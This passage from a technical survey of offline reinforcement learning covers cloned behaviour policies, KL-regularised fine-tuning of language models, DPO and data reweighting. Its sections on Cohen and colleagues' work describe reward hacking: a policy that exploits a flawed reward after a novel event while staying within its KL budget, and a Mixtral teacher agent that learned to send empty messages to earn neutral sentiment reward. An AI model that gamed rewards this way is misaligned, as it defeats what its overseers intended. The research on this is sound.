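In the experiments, the method could guarantee that performance would fall by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned. COPA, an earlier method, could guarantee this with only up to 0.008% poisoned. COPA also works only with a fixed list of actions and in environments without randomness.

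The certificate assumes a limit on the number of altered records and a known range of returns. It also requires an estimate of J, which is difficult to get without a simulator or real trials. Because the guarantee is relative to a policy trained on the clean log, it does not protect against the operators' own mistakes.

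## Errors in the copied behaviour policy, from robots to language models

A log records the actions people took, but not how likely they were to take them. Many methods that penalise distance from the behaviour policy therefore train a copy of it first and measure distance from the copy. The copy can have faults even when the log is accurate and every decision in it was good.

### Two habits and a single peak

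Prudencio and colleagues point out that a behaviour policy is hard to estimate when the data come from people, hand-written controllers or several policies at once. Counting how often each action followed each state fails when states rarely recur, so researchers usually train a network to predict a distribution over actions. They often use a normal distribution, which has a single peak.

Suppose half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle one metre to the left of its centre and half pass one metre to the right, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The best-fitting normal distribution has its mean at the centre of the obstacle and a standard deviation of about 1 metre. We can compare two learned policies, each with the same 0.1-metre scatter as the drivers, by their KL divergence from the real drivers and from the copy:

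| Learned policy | Distance from the drivers | Distance from the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the left | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Drives into the obstacle | 43 | 1.8 |

The copied policy reverses the order, so the penalty now favours a crash. The critic may not correct this, because the log contains no crashes. Prudencio and colleagues warn that policy constraints can fail dramatically when a single-peaked model is fitted to data with several peaks.

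A copy of the behaviour policy that can represent several peaks avoids the problem. Weighted cloning, as in IQL, needs no separate copy because it trains the learned policy directly on the recorded actions, but if that policy has a single peak, it can still average the two routes.

### A copy that is too certain away from its data

A copy can also misjudge how much people's actions vary. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied robots that start with a few expert recordings and then practise in a simulator, with a KL penalty on distance from a cloned policy. For normal distributions in one dimension, the penalty before multiplying by its strength is

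$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

where μ and σ are the learned policy's mean and standard deviation, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the copy's. If the means differ by 0.5, that difference adds 12.5 to the penalty when the copy's variance is 0.01, and 125 when it is 0.001. The pull on the policy grows by the same factor.

Cloning fits the variance only in the recorded states, and the training objective doesn't constrain it elsewhere. In a simulated task where a hand opens a door, the copy's variance was small along the expert's path and fell almost to zero away from it. The penalty was therefore strongest where there was the least evidence about what an expert would do.

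The researchers fixed the copy's mean actions at a level that earned 60% of the best return and changed only the variance. As they lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and the training gradients grew enormously, and the learned policy's return collapsed or improved more slowly. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because the copy still pulled the policy towards poor actions in unfamiliar states. Averaging several networks did not fully prevent the collapse either.

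The researchers replaced the network with a Gaussian process, which predicts an action from the recorded actions in similar states. Its variance rises as the similarity falls. On the door task, they gave several copies of the behaviour policy the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. Policies trained with the networks' variances reached at most 20% success and then got worse, while the one trained with the Gaussian process's variance reached nearly 100%.

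The Gaussian process is slower to run. On HalfCheetah, a round of training rose from 12 to 16 seconds with 1,000 recorded steps and from 12 to 47 seconds with 15,000. The computation needed to evaluate it grows with the square of the number of recorded steps, so it is poorly suited to a log of a million steps. Its uncertainty estimates also stay low near the recorded steps, so it does not correct the demonstrators' own mistakes.

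These robots kept practising, whereas a purely offline learner usually calculates the penalty in logged states, where the copied policy has data. The collapse should therefore do less harm during purely offline training, but it matters again when training produces new situations, as often happens with language models.

### Language models and the people they copy

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses, which is behaviour cloning. Developers often then train the model to maximise a reward, such as a predicted human rating, minus a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the reference is typically the model produced by supervised fine-tuning.

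The penalty is often meant to keep the model close to what a trusted person would do, but it measures distance from a copy of that person's policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail. KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, since it averages over the actions of the first. Training the copy makes the divergence of the person from the copy small, and the penalty limits the divergence of the learned policy from the copy, but neither limits the divergence of the learned policy from the person.

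In the earlier mug example, the operators never let go of a mug in mid-air, but the copy gave that action a probability of 0.1%. The operators' divergence from the copy is only about 0.001 nats (the unit when the formula uses natural logarithms). A policy that lets go half the time has a divergence of about 2.8 nats from the copy and an infinite divergence from the operators.

### Why more examples hardly help

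Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator does not necessarily remove this problem. They analyse a Bayesian imitator that assigns a weight to every computable rule a person might be following. Rules with shorter programs start with more weight, and the imitator then adjusts the weights according to how well each rule predicted the person's actions.

For every such rule, there is a variant that behaves identically until something happens that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward as effectively as possible. The two have made the same predictions so far, so no past example can reduce the variant's weight relative to the original. If the variants need Δ extra bits of code, the imitator gives them at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight it gives the originals.

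After the event, a learned policy can switch to pursuing the reward while keeping its total KL divergence from the copied policy to at most about Δ ln 2. If Δ is 100 extra bits, this bound is about 69 nats, whether the policy then takes a hundred actions or a million. The bound is low when the event and the reward are easy to describe. As the number of examples grows, the simplest events will already have occurred, so the remaining ones take more code to describe. However, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

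This is dangerous only if the reward is flawed in a way that makes pursuing it too well lead to bad outcomes. The theorem proves that such policies exist within the KL limit, but it doesn't prove that training would find them. No computer can run the ideal imitator, so the practical relevance depends on whether real language models have a similar weakness.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student, and the researchers trained an agent to play the teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The reference was Mixtral itself. They found a constant per-token penalty hard to tune, so they gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

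With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student answered with empty messages. The sentiment model scored an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few messages. Once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added very little KL divergence. The agent with 10 nats learned a partial version of the same behaviour.

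Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged the original Mixtral the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% of those with the 10-nat agent. Lengthening the conversation while keeping the total budget the same lowered the divergence per token, but empty messages were no less frequent. A low average divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that the model behaves like its reference.

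With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always produce a behaviour that the copy shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often, so the agent probably differed more from the teachers than from the copy, though they did not measure its difference from the teachers. The experiment supports the idea that training can amplify a simple behaviour to which the copy gives some probability, but it does not test the claim that highly rewarded behaviour is simple to describe.

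### An imitator that may decline to act

The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator as a solution. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three models put the chance of letting go of the mug at 0, 0.1% and 2%, and the chance of lowering it gently at 100%, 99.9% and 98%. The imitator uses 0 for letting go and 98% for lowering. With the remaining 2% probability, it asks a person for help instead of acting.

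If the set contains the correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person.

The imitator keeps a model in its set if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the more likely ones. A small enough α keeps the correct model in the set at every step with high probability, provided that it was among the initial candidates. But a smaller α also admits more models, so they disagree more and the imitator requests help more often.

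The available guarantee on these requests, that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time, is fairly weak. A request probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy it and result in about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The method is also impossible to compute exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. A group of trained networks could stand in for the set of models, but the guarantee would fail if the group left out the correct model.

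As with any other reference for a KL penalty, even a perfect copy of a person's behaviour would preserve that person's faults and rule out better actions the person never takes.

Rudner and colleagues loosen the penalty where the copied policy has little evidence, while Cohen and colleagues tighten it, because they make different assumptions about the reward. In Rudner and colleagues' work, a simulated hand can try an unfamiliar movement, and the reward correctly records whether the door opened. Cohen and colleagues worry about rewards that become misleading when a policy optimises them too well. An offline learner can't try unfamiliar movements, so the stricter approach suits it better.

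### Direct preference optimisation

Language models can also learn from a fixed set of comparisons. Each entry contains a prompt, a response that a person or another model chose, and one they rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these entries without a separate reward model and, in its standard form, without generating new responses. It is offline learning in which the whole response counts as one action.

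DPO starts from the KL solution given earlier, in which the learned policy is proportional to the reference policy multiplied by e^(r/β). Here r is the reward for a response and β is the penalty strength. Rearranging gives

$$r = \beta \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \text{a term shared by all responses to the prompt}$$

DPO assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The shared term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a training loss for each pair:

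$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The margin Δ is the log of how many times more likely the model is to give the chosen response than the rejected one, and Δ_ref is the same quantity for the reference model. Training lowers the loss by raising Δ relative to Δ_ref.

Suppose people prefer the chosen response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, but the reference model is 20 times as likely to give the rejected one, a log-odds margin of −3. By the earlier log-odds formula, the ideal solution's margin is the reference's margin plus the reward gap divided by β. With β = 1, the margin is −2, so the trained model is still about seven times as likely to give the rejected response. With β = 0.1, the margin is 7, so the trained model favours the chosen response.

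### How a poor reference slows the correction

The reference also affects how strongly each pair influences training. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a current margin of −1. The model still favours the rejected response, but less strongly than the reference does. DPO therefore gives the pair a weight of only 0.12, compared with 0.73 under a neutral reference.

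The researchers measured reference margins for three versions of a Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, a public set of scored responses. Better references gave the rejected response the higher probability less often, but even the best did so for about 45% of pairs. The probability of a whole response generally falls with length, so some negative margins may reflect longer chosen responses rather than errors in the reference model.

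HyPO replaces negative reference margins with zero and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. On instruction-following tests, it achieved an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO. This suggests that much of the reference model's influence on pairs with negative margins was harmful, although it still restrained training on the other pairs.

Weakening the penalty everywhere is less selective. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β for two models. The scores below come from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The last column shows how often the first model gave the better response of a pair the higher probability:

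| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Pairs Mistral ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 61% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate text | 70% |

Weakening the penalty kept improving the ranking, but below a certain strength the answers got worse. The ranking covers only two recorded responses, while the model can produce countless others. This is the same trade-off as with the robots. The best penalty strength differed between the models.

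A better reference model can help without weakening the penalty. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that a stronger reference raised Mistral's score from 16.25 to 20.25 in one study. Liu and colleagues found that the gain depended on the reference being similar to the model in training. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first trains a reference on preference data, then uses it to guide a second round of training. This worked better when both rounds used the same data, but it requires extra computation.

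### The quality of chosen and rejected responses

The responses in the comparisons can matter more than the choice of reference. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, collected five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them from best to worst. They then trained the same model on different pairings. On UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval 2 scores were:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Score |
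|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response added almost 11 points, while changing the rejected response made a difference of about 3. In a separate test with identical chosen responses, widening the quality gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. *AIR* (2025) controlled for the score gap and found a similar pattern. Pairs with highly rated chosen responses produced results 9.35 points better overall than pairs with poorly rated ones.

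Poor chosen responses can undo earlier training. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 74.3 before DPO to 66.5 after training on low-quality chosen responses. Even with the best chosen responses it fell to 72.3, so DPO on this dataset did some harm to that skill regardless of response quality. Mathematics scores on both datasets changed much less. The strong AlpacaEval results may partly reflect similar preferences in the model that ranked the training responses and the model that judged the answers.

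DPO can come close to plain cloning. Pan and colleagues used the best responses as the chosen ones and generated the rejected ones from the model as it trained. DPO on these pairs scored 37.6 on UltraFeedback, against 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. They show that for small β the two methods make nearly the same updates, apart from a penalty on distance from the reference.

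They also argue that the chosen responses set a ceiling on quality. Their formula for the ideal result of standard DPO is

$$\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where π_w and π_l are the frequencies of a response among the chosen and rejected ones. With β = 0.1, the ratio enters to the tenth power. A response that appears twice as often among the chosen as among the rejected gets a factor of about 1,000, so the model could concentrate on the best of the chosen responses and exceed their average quality. The experiments are better evidence of dependence on the chosen responses than the formula is of a ceiling.

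Responses missing from the data are a further problem. Pan and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, training gives no signal to raise the probability of a good response that never appears. Real networks can still change the probability of such responses, often regardless of their quality. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the probabilities of both recorded responses can fall, which shifts probability to responses outside the data. Suppose the chosen response starts at 30% and the rejected one at 20%, and training lowers them to 20% and 2%. The loss improves because the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to 10, but the share of probability on responses that nobody compared also rises, from 50% to 78%.

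### Replies to hotel reviews

Hotel managers' replies to online reviews show how imperfect human examples affect a trained model. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, trained a Llama 2 model on 1,200 TripAdvisor reviews and the managers' replies. They removed poor replies, including some that attacked the guest, but acknowledge that the rest were still imperfect.

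Cloning hotel managers' replies to reviews introduced an error that the managers had not made. A manager might explain that the hotel was full that night, which was true but was not in the review. A model trained to produce such details from the review alone learns to invent them. In a test on 40 negative reviews, this model averaged 5.8 invented facts per reply. Wang and Ge used GPT-4 to extract the extra facts from the managers' replies and added them to the training inputs, which reduced the average to 0.07.

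They then addressed the quality of the replies themselves. DPO penalises distance from a reference cloned from the managers, and Wang and Ge argue that this holds the model too close to flawed examples. They wanted a support constraint, which would allow any reply the managers might plausibly have written, however rarely. To approximate one, they trained a second model, p, to estimate how likely a human reply is, and added this term to the objective:

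$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ln p(y)\big]$$

The term does not clearly loosen the constraint, because it leaves the original KL penalty in place and gives more credit to more common replies. In the reward-maximising form from which DPO derives, the solution becomes proportional to π_ref · p^(λ/β) · e^(r/β). If p matches the reference and λ equals β, a reply that was nine times as common as another is favoured 81 to 1, instead of 9 to 1, before reward is taken into account. The term helps a rare but better reply only if the second model assigns it a higher probability than the reference does.

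The paper also proves a performance bound that depends on how well the reference policy covers the best policy, rather than every policy. One part of the bound is (β + λ)C, where C is the average of 1/π_ref over the best policy's replies. For a 100-token reply whose tokens each have probability one half, 1/π_ref is about 10³⁰, so the bound is uninformative for text of ordinary length.

Removing the term lowered the main score on negative reviews from 0.209 to 0.177. But the score measures similarity to the managers' replies, so imitating those replies more closely could also raise it. Human evaluations are better evidence that the model improved on the managers. On positive reviews, evaluators preferred the model's reply 50% of the time and the manager's 39%, and the model also did better on negative reviews. Those comparisons used the complete method, including the extracted facts and the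 constructed preference pairs, so they do not show how much the added term contributed.

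## Changing what is imitated: filtering, reweighting and replacing actions

If imitating poor decisions limits a policy, one remedy is to keep the imitation term and improve the data the policy imitates. A learner can give the better records more weight, drop the worst, or replace recorded actions with better ones. It can also keep every record and label each one with how well its action turned out.

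### Reweighting as a change of behaviour policy

Training normally draws log entries at random with equal probability. Drawing one operator's entries twice as often has the same effect as a log in which that operator had done twice as much of the work. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, put this as a formula. If episode i has weight w_i and comes from policy μ_i, which visits state s with frequency d_i(s), the weighted log has the behaviour policy

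$$\mu_w(a|s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i(s)\,\mu_i(a|s)}{\sum_i w_i\, d_i(s)}$$

Its expected return is the weighted average of the returns of the separate policies.

Suppose a skilled operator puts 90% of mugs in the middle of the shelf, a novice puts 10% there, and each handles half the mugs. The imitation term then pulls the learned policy towards putting 50% of mugs in the middle. With weights of 0.8 for the skilled operator and 0.2 for the novice, it pulls towards 74%. This reweighting only requires changing how the learning algorithm samples the log.

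To choose the weights, Hong and colleagues maximise the weighted average return plus a bonus for spreading the weight over many episodes. Without the bonus, the single best episode would receive all of it. The solution is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{G_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{G_j/T}}$$

where G_i is the episode's return, rescaled so that the worst in the log is 0 and the best is 1. The temperature T sets how evenly the weight is spread.

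Take a log with 5 episodes worth 1 and 95 worth 0. At T = 0.2, each good episode counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as a bad one. The good ones together receive 5 × 148 / (5 × 148 + 95), or about 89% of the weight, and the average return of the behaviour policy rises from 0.05 to 0.89. The cost is that the learner now relies on very few recordings. A common measure of this is the effective number of episodes, 1/Σw²:

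| Temperature | Weight on the 5 good episodes | Effective number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5% | 100 |
| 1 | 13% | 89 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 47 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 5 |

Weighting episodes by their returns has an advantage over weakening the imitation penalty, because it relies on recorded returns rather than the critic's estimates. In the earlier example with two decisions, a KL penalty of strength 1 led the robot to put 23% of mugs in the middle and to let go of 2% of them in mid-air. If middle placements return 1 and edge placements 0, return weighting at T = 0.2 raises the middle's share of the log from 10% to 94%. With the same penalty, the policy then uses the middle 98% of the time. It still lets go of 2% of mugs in mid-air, because the log has no episodes of this whose weight could be increased.

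However, a single weight for a whole episode doesn't separate its good actions from its bad ones. If one operator grips well but places badly, and another does the reverse, every episode fails and gets the same weight. The critic is still needed to estimate which half of each episode was good.

### Positive-sided variance

Reweighting can only help if some episodes are much better than the average. Hong and colleagues measure this with the positive-sided variance of the returns:

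$$\mathbb{V}_+[G] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; G-\mathbb{E}[G])^2\big]$$

This is the ordinary variance with every below-average episode contributing zero. If a fraction p of episodes earns 1 and the rest earn 0, it equals p(1 − p)². It is 0.045 when 5% of episodes succeed and 0.002 when 95% succeed, although the ordinary variance is the same in both cases. It peaks at about 0.15 when a third of episodes succeed. A log from a pure expert and a log from a pure novice both score 0, because neither contains an episode better than its own average.

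Among datasets with similar average returns, weighting produced larger gains on those with higher positive-sided variance. Neither the weights nor this measure distinguishes high returns due to luck from those due to better actions, so a log of lottery ticket purchases could also have high positive-sided variance.

### Tests on 62 datasets

Hong and colleagues compared return weighting with equal weights and with percentage filtering, which keeps only the 10% of episodes with the highest returns. They used 62 datasets and trained cloning, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC on each with five random seeds. Thirty were ordinary D4RL datasets. They built the other 32 from recordings of the robots HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, mixing those of a random policy with 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of medium or expert recordings.

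Averaged over the mixed datasets, 5 to 10% of good recordings were enough for the weighted versions to match what the same algorithms achieved with full expert data and equal weights. The average hides a large difference between robots, which is easiest to see in the scores for cloning:

| Robot | Expert share | Equal weights | Top 10% only | Return weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1% | 4 | 3 | 16 |
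| | 5% | 4 | 5 | 87 |
| | 10% | 5 | 6 | 105 |
| | 50% | 4 | 86 | 110 |
| HalfCheetah | 1% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| | 5% | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| | 10% | 2 | 77 | 76 |
| | 50% | 80 | 40 | 92 |

Cloning pure expert data scores 109 on Hopper and 92 on HalfCheetah. By that standard, 5% expert data was nearly enough for Hopper but far from enough for HalfCheetah. When all the data was weighted equally, the score on Hopper was 4 even with half the data from an expert, probably because averaging an expert's action with a random one makes the robot fall.

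The filter's results depend heavily on whether its cut-off matches the share of good episodes in the log. On HalfCheetah with 10% expert data, the top tenth of episodes is exactly the expert part, and filtering did as well as weighting. With 5% expert data, half of what the filter keeps is random. With 50%, the filter discards four-fifths of the expert episodes, and it scored half as much as weighting all episodes equally.

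Hopper looks like an exception, since filtering also failed there with 10% expert data. This is probably because a random policy falls over almost immediately, so its data consists of many short episodes. The reported positive-sided variance for this dataset is 0.0029, about what we would expect if 0.3% of the episodes came from the expert. A filter that keeps a tenth of the episodes would then keep far too many. Exponential weights work better because they depend on how good an episode is rather than on its rank.

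Weighting made little difference overall on the ordinary D4RL datasets. Hong and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen weighted run beats an equally weighted one around 50% of the time on these datasets, compared with more than 70% on the mixed ones. Cloning benefited most. Its score on Hopper's medium-expert data rose from 53 to 110, but on the medium data, where most episodes are about equally good, it rose only from 52 to 54. CQL, IQL and TD3+BC still did better than cloning when all of them used the weights, so a critic still helps when the data is well chosen.

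### Lucky starts and density ratios

A high return can reflect an easy start instead of skill. Suppose a clumsy operator whose mugs start next to the shelf gets a return of 0.9 per episode, while a skilled one who must fetch them from across the room gets 0.6. At T = 0.2, return weighting gives the clumsy operator's episodes about 4.5 times as much weight.

Advantage weighting corrects for this by subtracting the average return for the starting state before calculating the weight. If the average is 0.95 for starts beside the shelf and 0.4 for starts across the room, the clumsy episode is 0.05 below average and the skilled one 0.2 above. The skilled episode then counts about 3.5 times as much as the clumsy one. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the two kinds of weighting gave nearly the same results, but D4RL's walking robots always start in almost the same position, so there was little to correct.

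Both methods need complete episodes. If a recording stops before the mug reaches the shelf, its return is 0 however well the operator was doing. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, therefore learn a separate weight for each state and action. The weight w(s, a) is a density ratio: the share of that pair in an imagined better log, divided by its share in the real one. A neural network learns the weights by maximising

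$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big] \;-\; \lambda_F\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w(s')-w(s,a))^2\big] \;-\; \lambda_K\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first term puts weight on rewarded steps. On its own, it would favour the step where the mug touches the shelf and ignore the steps before it. The second term prevents this by requiring each state's weight to match the weight of the steps that lead into it, because a policy can't put down more mugs than it picks up. Where operators chose different actions in the same state, the network can still raise the weight of one action and lower the weight of the other, which a single weight for the whole episode can't do. The last term keeps the imagined log close to the real one so that a few rare entries don't dominate.

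The network trains alongside the policy. Weighting both the value term and the imitation term worked better than weighting the imitation term alone. The researchers argue that weighting only the imitation term leaves the policy unrestrained in low-weight states, where it can exploit the critic's errors.

The comparison covered 72 mixed datasets, with three runs each:

- On 32 datasets with similar starting states, density-ratio weighting beat equal weights but not advantage weighting. Using advantage weights to start the training of the density ratios improved on density ratios alone.
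- On eight datasets cut to 50,000 steps, density ratios did better than advantage weighting or filtering when combined with CQL, and about as well as advantage weighting when combined with IQL or TD3+BC.
- On 32 datasets with varied starting states and episode lengths, equal weights and advantage weighting both did markedly worse than before, and density ratios beat every alternative.

Hong and colleagues argue that advantage weighting fails on the varied data because it estimates the value of each starting state from recorded returns, which are unreliable when recordings differ in length. Real logs of human work often look more like the varied datasets than the standard benchmarks, so results on them are a better guide to practice. But their method has no theoretical guarantee, and its network satisfies the matching condition only approximately.

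### Lucky outcomes and false rewards

Chance events after an episode starts can also distort the weights. The trajectory-weighting paper gives an example with two actions. One always earns 0.6, and the other is a coin flip that earns 1 or 0. If a filter keeps only episodes with returns above 0.8, every remaining episode is a winning coin flip. The filtered log has an average return of 1, but a policy cloned from it earns 0.5 on average.

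Exponential weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the log contains both actions equally often, setting T = 0.2 raises the coin flip's share of the weight from 50% to 79%, because its wins are weighted so heavily. The weighted log has an average return of 0.91, but a policy cloned from it earns about 0.52, less than the 0.55 it would earn with equal weights. A critic trained on the same weighted sample doesn't help, because the sample contains almost no losing flips and the critic therefore values the coin flip at 0.99.

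Hong and colleagues proved their guarantee only for tasks in which nothing is random except the starting state. They then tested CQL on three simple control tasks where, at each step, the chosen action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. Return weighting and advantage weighting still beat equal weighting. But this noise affects every policy alike, so the episodes with the highest returns still come mostly from the better policies. A harder test would include a reckless action that sometimes produces the best return in the log.

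All of these methods also depend on correct rewards. Plain cloning is immune to false rewards, but once the returns determine the weights, a false reward changes the imitation target. Suppose that in the log with 5 successes and 95 failures, a software fault records five of the failures as successes. Those five make up 5% of the log, but at T = 0.2 they receive 47% of the weight. (The density-ratio method described earlier for poisoned data avoids this by comparing entries with a vetted set instead of using rewards.)

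Filtering by outcome creates a similar problem when the log omits a cause of the outcome. In the earlier hospital log, which omitted severity, half of all patients received the drug, but only 44% of the survivors did. A policy cloned from the survivors would prescribe the drug less often than the physicians did, even though it helps every patient.

### Replacing recorded actions

Filtering and weighting can only select from the actions in the log. If every operator placed mugs too far forward, no set of weights will produce an action that places a mug in the best spot. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, whose theorem on the performance ceiling appeared earlier, gives an algorithm that replaces some of the recorded actions with new ones.

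The base algorithm, for example TD3+BC, first runs unchanged for half of the training. After that, each time it samples a state and a logged action, it does the following:

1. It calculates the direction in which a small change to the actor's current action would raise the critic's estimate fastest.
2. It takes a candidate action from the target actor, a copy of the actor that changes more slowly and is therefore more stable.
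3. It measures the angle between the uphill direction and the line from the current action to the candidate, and does the same for the logged action. Whichever lies closer to the uphill direction becomes the imitation target.
4. If the candidate wins, the imitation term for that sample receives a weight between 0 and 1, which falls as the candidate's estimated value moves away from the usual value of recorded actions in that state.

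In the earlier placement example, the best spot is (0, 0) and TD3+BC settles at (1.6, 1.6). A logged action of (2, 2) lies directly downhill. If the target actor outputs (1.5, 1.6), the line to it is 45 degrees from the uphill direction, so the algorithm replaces the logged action. The substitute is only 0.1 from the actor's current action, against 0.57 for the logged one, so it exerts very little pull and the value term can move the actor towards the best spot. The algorithm would keep a logged action of (1, 1), which lies directly uphill. In effect, it removes most of the imitation wherever the logged action lies downhill according to the critic.

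That makes it as dependent on the critic as a weaker penalty is, which is why step 4 matters. The weight is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|Q(s,\hat a)-V(s)|}{\tau\,\sigma(s)}\right)$$

where â is the candidate, V(s) and σ(s) are the average and the spread of the critic's values for recorded actions, and τ is a setting. With τ = 0.5, a candidate one spread away from the average gets a weight of 0.14, and one three spreads away gets 0.002. The formula treats a real improvement and an overestimate of the same size alike. A small weight also doesn't restore the pull towards the logged action, so it is not obvious why it should keep training stable.

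The experiments suggest that it does. Without the weight, TD3+BC's average over nine datasets was 74.3, slightly below the 75.3 of the unmodified algorithm. By the published scores, its average on the three medium-expert datasets fell from about 100 to about 81. With the weight, the nine-dataset average rose to 87.7:

| Dataset | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 59.3 → 101.8 | 48.3 → 49.5 | 83.7 → 86.0 |
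| Medium-replay | 60.9 → 101.4 | 44.6 → 45.4 | 81.8 → 87.1 |
| Medium-expert | 98.0 → 111.6 | 90.7 → 95.1 | 110.1 → 111.7 |

Hopper accounts for about 86% of the total gain. Scores on the other six datasets rose by an average of 2.6 points. The policy trained on HalfCheetah's medium data stayed below half of expert level, so either the critic provided no direction for improvement or something other than imitation limited the policy.

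The method also improved the average scores of four other algorithms, though some individual scores fell. IQL's average in the AntMaze mazes rose from 57.1 to 70.8. TD3+BC's rose only from 0.2 to 2.0, which fits the earlier suspicion that errors in its critic cause its poor results in long mazes. EDP, a diffusion-based method, fell from 95.8 to 93.1 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data and from 73.3 to 72.1 in one maze, though the drop in the maze was well within the reported variation. SSAR, which already varies the strength of its constraint from state to state, fell from 112.5 to 111.5 on Walker2d's medium-expert data.

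To test whether new actions were necessary, the researchers also tried dropping logged actions that pointed downhill. This raised TD3+BC's average by 3.4 points, compared with 12.4 for replacement. The dropping rule lacked the weight from step 4, so the comparison does not fully isolate the value of the substitute actions.

The researchers prove that one small step towards the substitute action raises the critic's estimate at least as much as a step towards the logged action, up to a small error. The proof assumes that the two targets are about equally far from the actor's current action. This assumption is doubtful late in training, when the target actor's action is usually much closer than the logged one. The method also needs continuous actions, because the critic has no gradient over a list of separate moves. The researchers chose τ according to the type of dataset: 0.3 for medium-expert,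 0.5 for medium and 1 for medium-replay. A company with a single log of unknown quality would have to guess which τ to use.

### Conditioning on return

A learner can also imitate every action, good and bad, and learn which is which. The decision transformer, which did well on small corrupted logs, works this way. Given a high target return, it produces the kind of action that preceded high returns in the log. It learns from poor episodes which actions precede low returns, and need not repeat them.

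In the coin-flip example, someone who asks the model for a return of 1 gets the gamble every time, because only winning flips had that return in the log. The policy then earns 0.5 on average, although asking for 0.6 would have earned 0.6. Hong and colleagues note that several methods of this kind need deterministic tasks. The model also has little data to guide it when the requested return is higher than any in the log. If every recorded episode failed, either at the grip or at the placement, no example shows what an operator does in a successful episode.

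### Conditioning on advantage

Labelling single actions by their advantage deals with some of this. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot policy that the company Physical Intelligence trained this way. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.

The researchers first train a value function to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. People mark each episode as a success or a failure. Every step deducts 1 point, and a failure deducts a large additional amount. An action's advantage is how much better the next steps went than the value function had predicted. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the model's input for that action includes the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The model learns to reproduce all the actions, given their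 labels. When the trained model is used, the label is always positive.

By Bayes' rule, the resulting policy is

$$\pi(a\,|\,\text{positive}) = \frac{\pi_b(a)\,P(\text{positive}\,|\,a)}{P(\text{positive})}$$

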